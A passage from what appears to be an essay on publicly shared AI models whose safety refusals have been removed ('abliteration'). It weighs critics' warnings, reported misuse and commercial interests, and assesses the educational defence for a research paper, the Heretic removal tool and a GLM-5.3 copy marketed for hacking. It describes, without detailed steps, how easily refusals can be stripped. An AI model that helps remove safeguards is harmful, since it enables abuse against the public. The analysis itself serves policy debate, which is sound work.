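Critics of modified models accept that researchers and defenders use them, but object to making them available to everybody. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, called freely distributed modified models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that frontier capability was now available to anyone "regardless of intent, with no guardrails". He later told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic".

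Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them for harm. The comparison isn't quite right, because preliminary experiments by Arditi and colleagues suggested that a model keeps its personality after its refusals are removed, which fits the cheerful tone that Hunter noticed. But Yoon's prediction doesn't depend on the comparison, since people can do plenty of damage with a friendly model that answers every question.

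There is some evidence of misuse, though it is hard to interpret. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reported that people had widely abused uncensored models to produce hateful and violent material, malicious code and erotic role-play, some of it involving children. The paper found 25 models with more than a million downloads each. One of these, with over 19 million, has the name of an ordinary release by the French developer Mistral, so some of the downloads probably had nothing to do with removing safeguards.

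Gizmodo called it reckless to deal with excessive refusals by removing safeguards altogether. This is a good reply to security defenders who complain about blocked work, because most of the refusals that a removal tool strips out are unrelated to that work. They need a model that refuses fewer security requests, and developers could provide one without changing how it answers questions about nerve agents.

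Both sides include people with something to sell. Kurtz's company, CrowdStrike, sells protection against attackers, so it gains when customers are worried. On the other side, Abliteration.ai introduced a cheaper version of its model in the same week that website owners were rushing to fix PHP. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for computing on one of Hartford's projects, although he said it had no control over the work. Schwartz's company sells safety testing to AI developers, which makes his admission that modified models have legitimate uses more credible. Neither Woodward nor Yoon has an obvious commercial stake, and Weidmann gave Heretic away.

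### Three cases

A host can test an educational claim by asking what the repository shares, how its owner markets it and who can get it. It should also ask what legitimate users would lose if the owner restricted access, because people who defend a repository usually describe its benefits without saying how many of those benefits depend on public access.

The educational and research defence is strong for a paper published with its code, such as one on how models refuse, because readers get both an explanation and the means to check it. Its authors write for other researchers and state the limits of their results. People who want to build a removal tool can also read the paper, which is a real drawback. But keeping the code private would make it harder for other laboratories to catch mistakes, while a capable programmer could still rebuild a simple method from the paper's description, so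 the public code probably adds little to the danger of the paper. The authors could warn developers before they publish, as security researchers do. This would not protect models that are already out, but it might change a release that a developer was about to make.

A general removal tool, such as Heretic, is harder to judge. Students can learn from its source code, and safety teams can use it to measure what a model would do without safeguards. But most users do not need to understand the code. NPR reported that Heretic needs only two lines of instructions from the user. Heretic's description advertises the removal of censorship and mentions no criminal use.

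If GitHub put a safeguard-removal tool behind a login, established research groups would hardly be affected, and they could write their own version if they had to. Independent researchers who want to stay anonymous would lose more. The educational defence therefore has some merit, but it supports keeping the code available for study more than it supports making the tool as easy as possible for everyone to run. A better argument for keeping the tool fully open is that there is only weak evidence that takedowns work. Weidmann's case against censorship is another, for those who accept it.

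The educational and research defence is weakest for a modified model advertised for attacks, such as the GLM-5.3 copy that Hugging Face removed in October 2026. The copy consisted of finished weights, from which a reader learns nothing, and its uploader marketed it for offensive hacking. Authorised testers do offensive work too, but the uploader had offered the model on a public hub, where there is no way to tell them from criminals.

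Legitimate users would lose little from a narrower release. Testers with the right hardware can make their own copy, and others could use a hosted service that checks its customers. Z.ai had already started with selected security partners for GLM-5.3, holding back the model's weights for two weeks. Small firms and independent testers would lose the most, since they may have neither the hardware to make a copy nor the contacts to be selected.

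The uploader's other modified GLM-5.3, which stayed online behind a set of conditions, has almost the same claim to the educational and research defence. Its title did not mention attacks, so moderators had less reason to suspect the uploader's purpose, but researchers could learn no more from it than from the version that Hugging Face removed.
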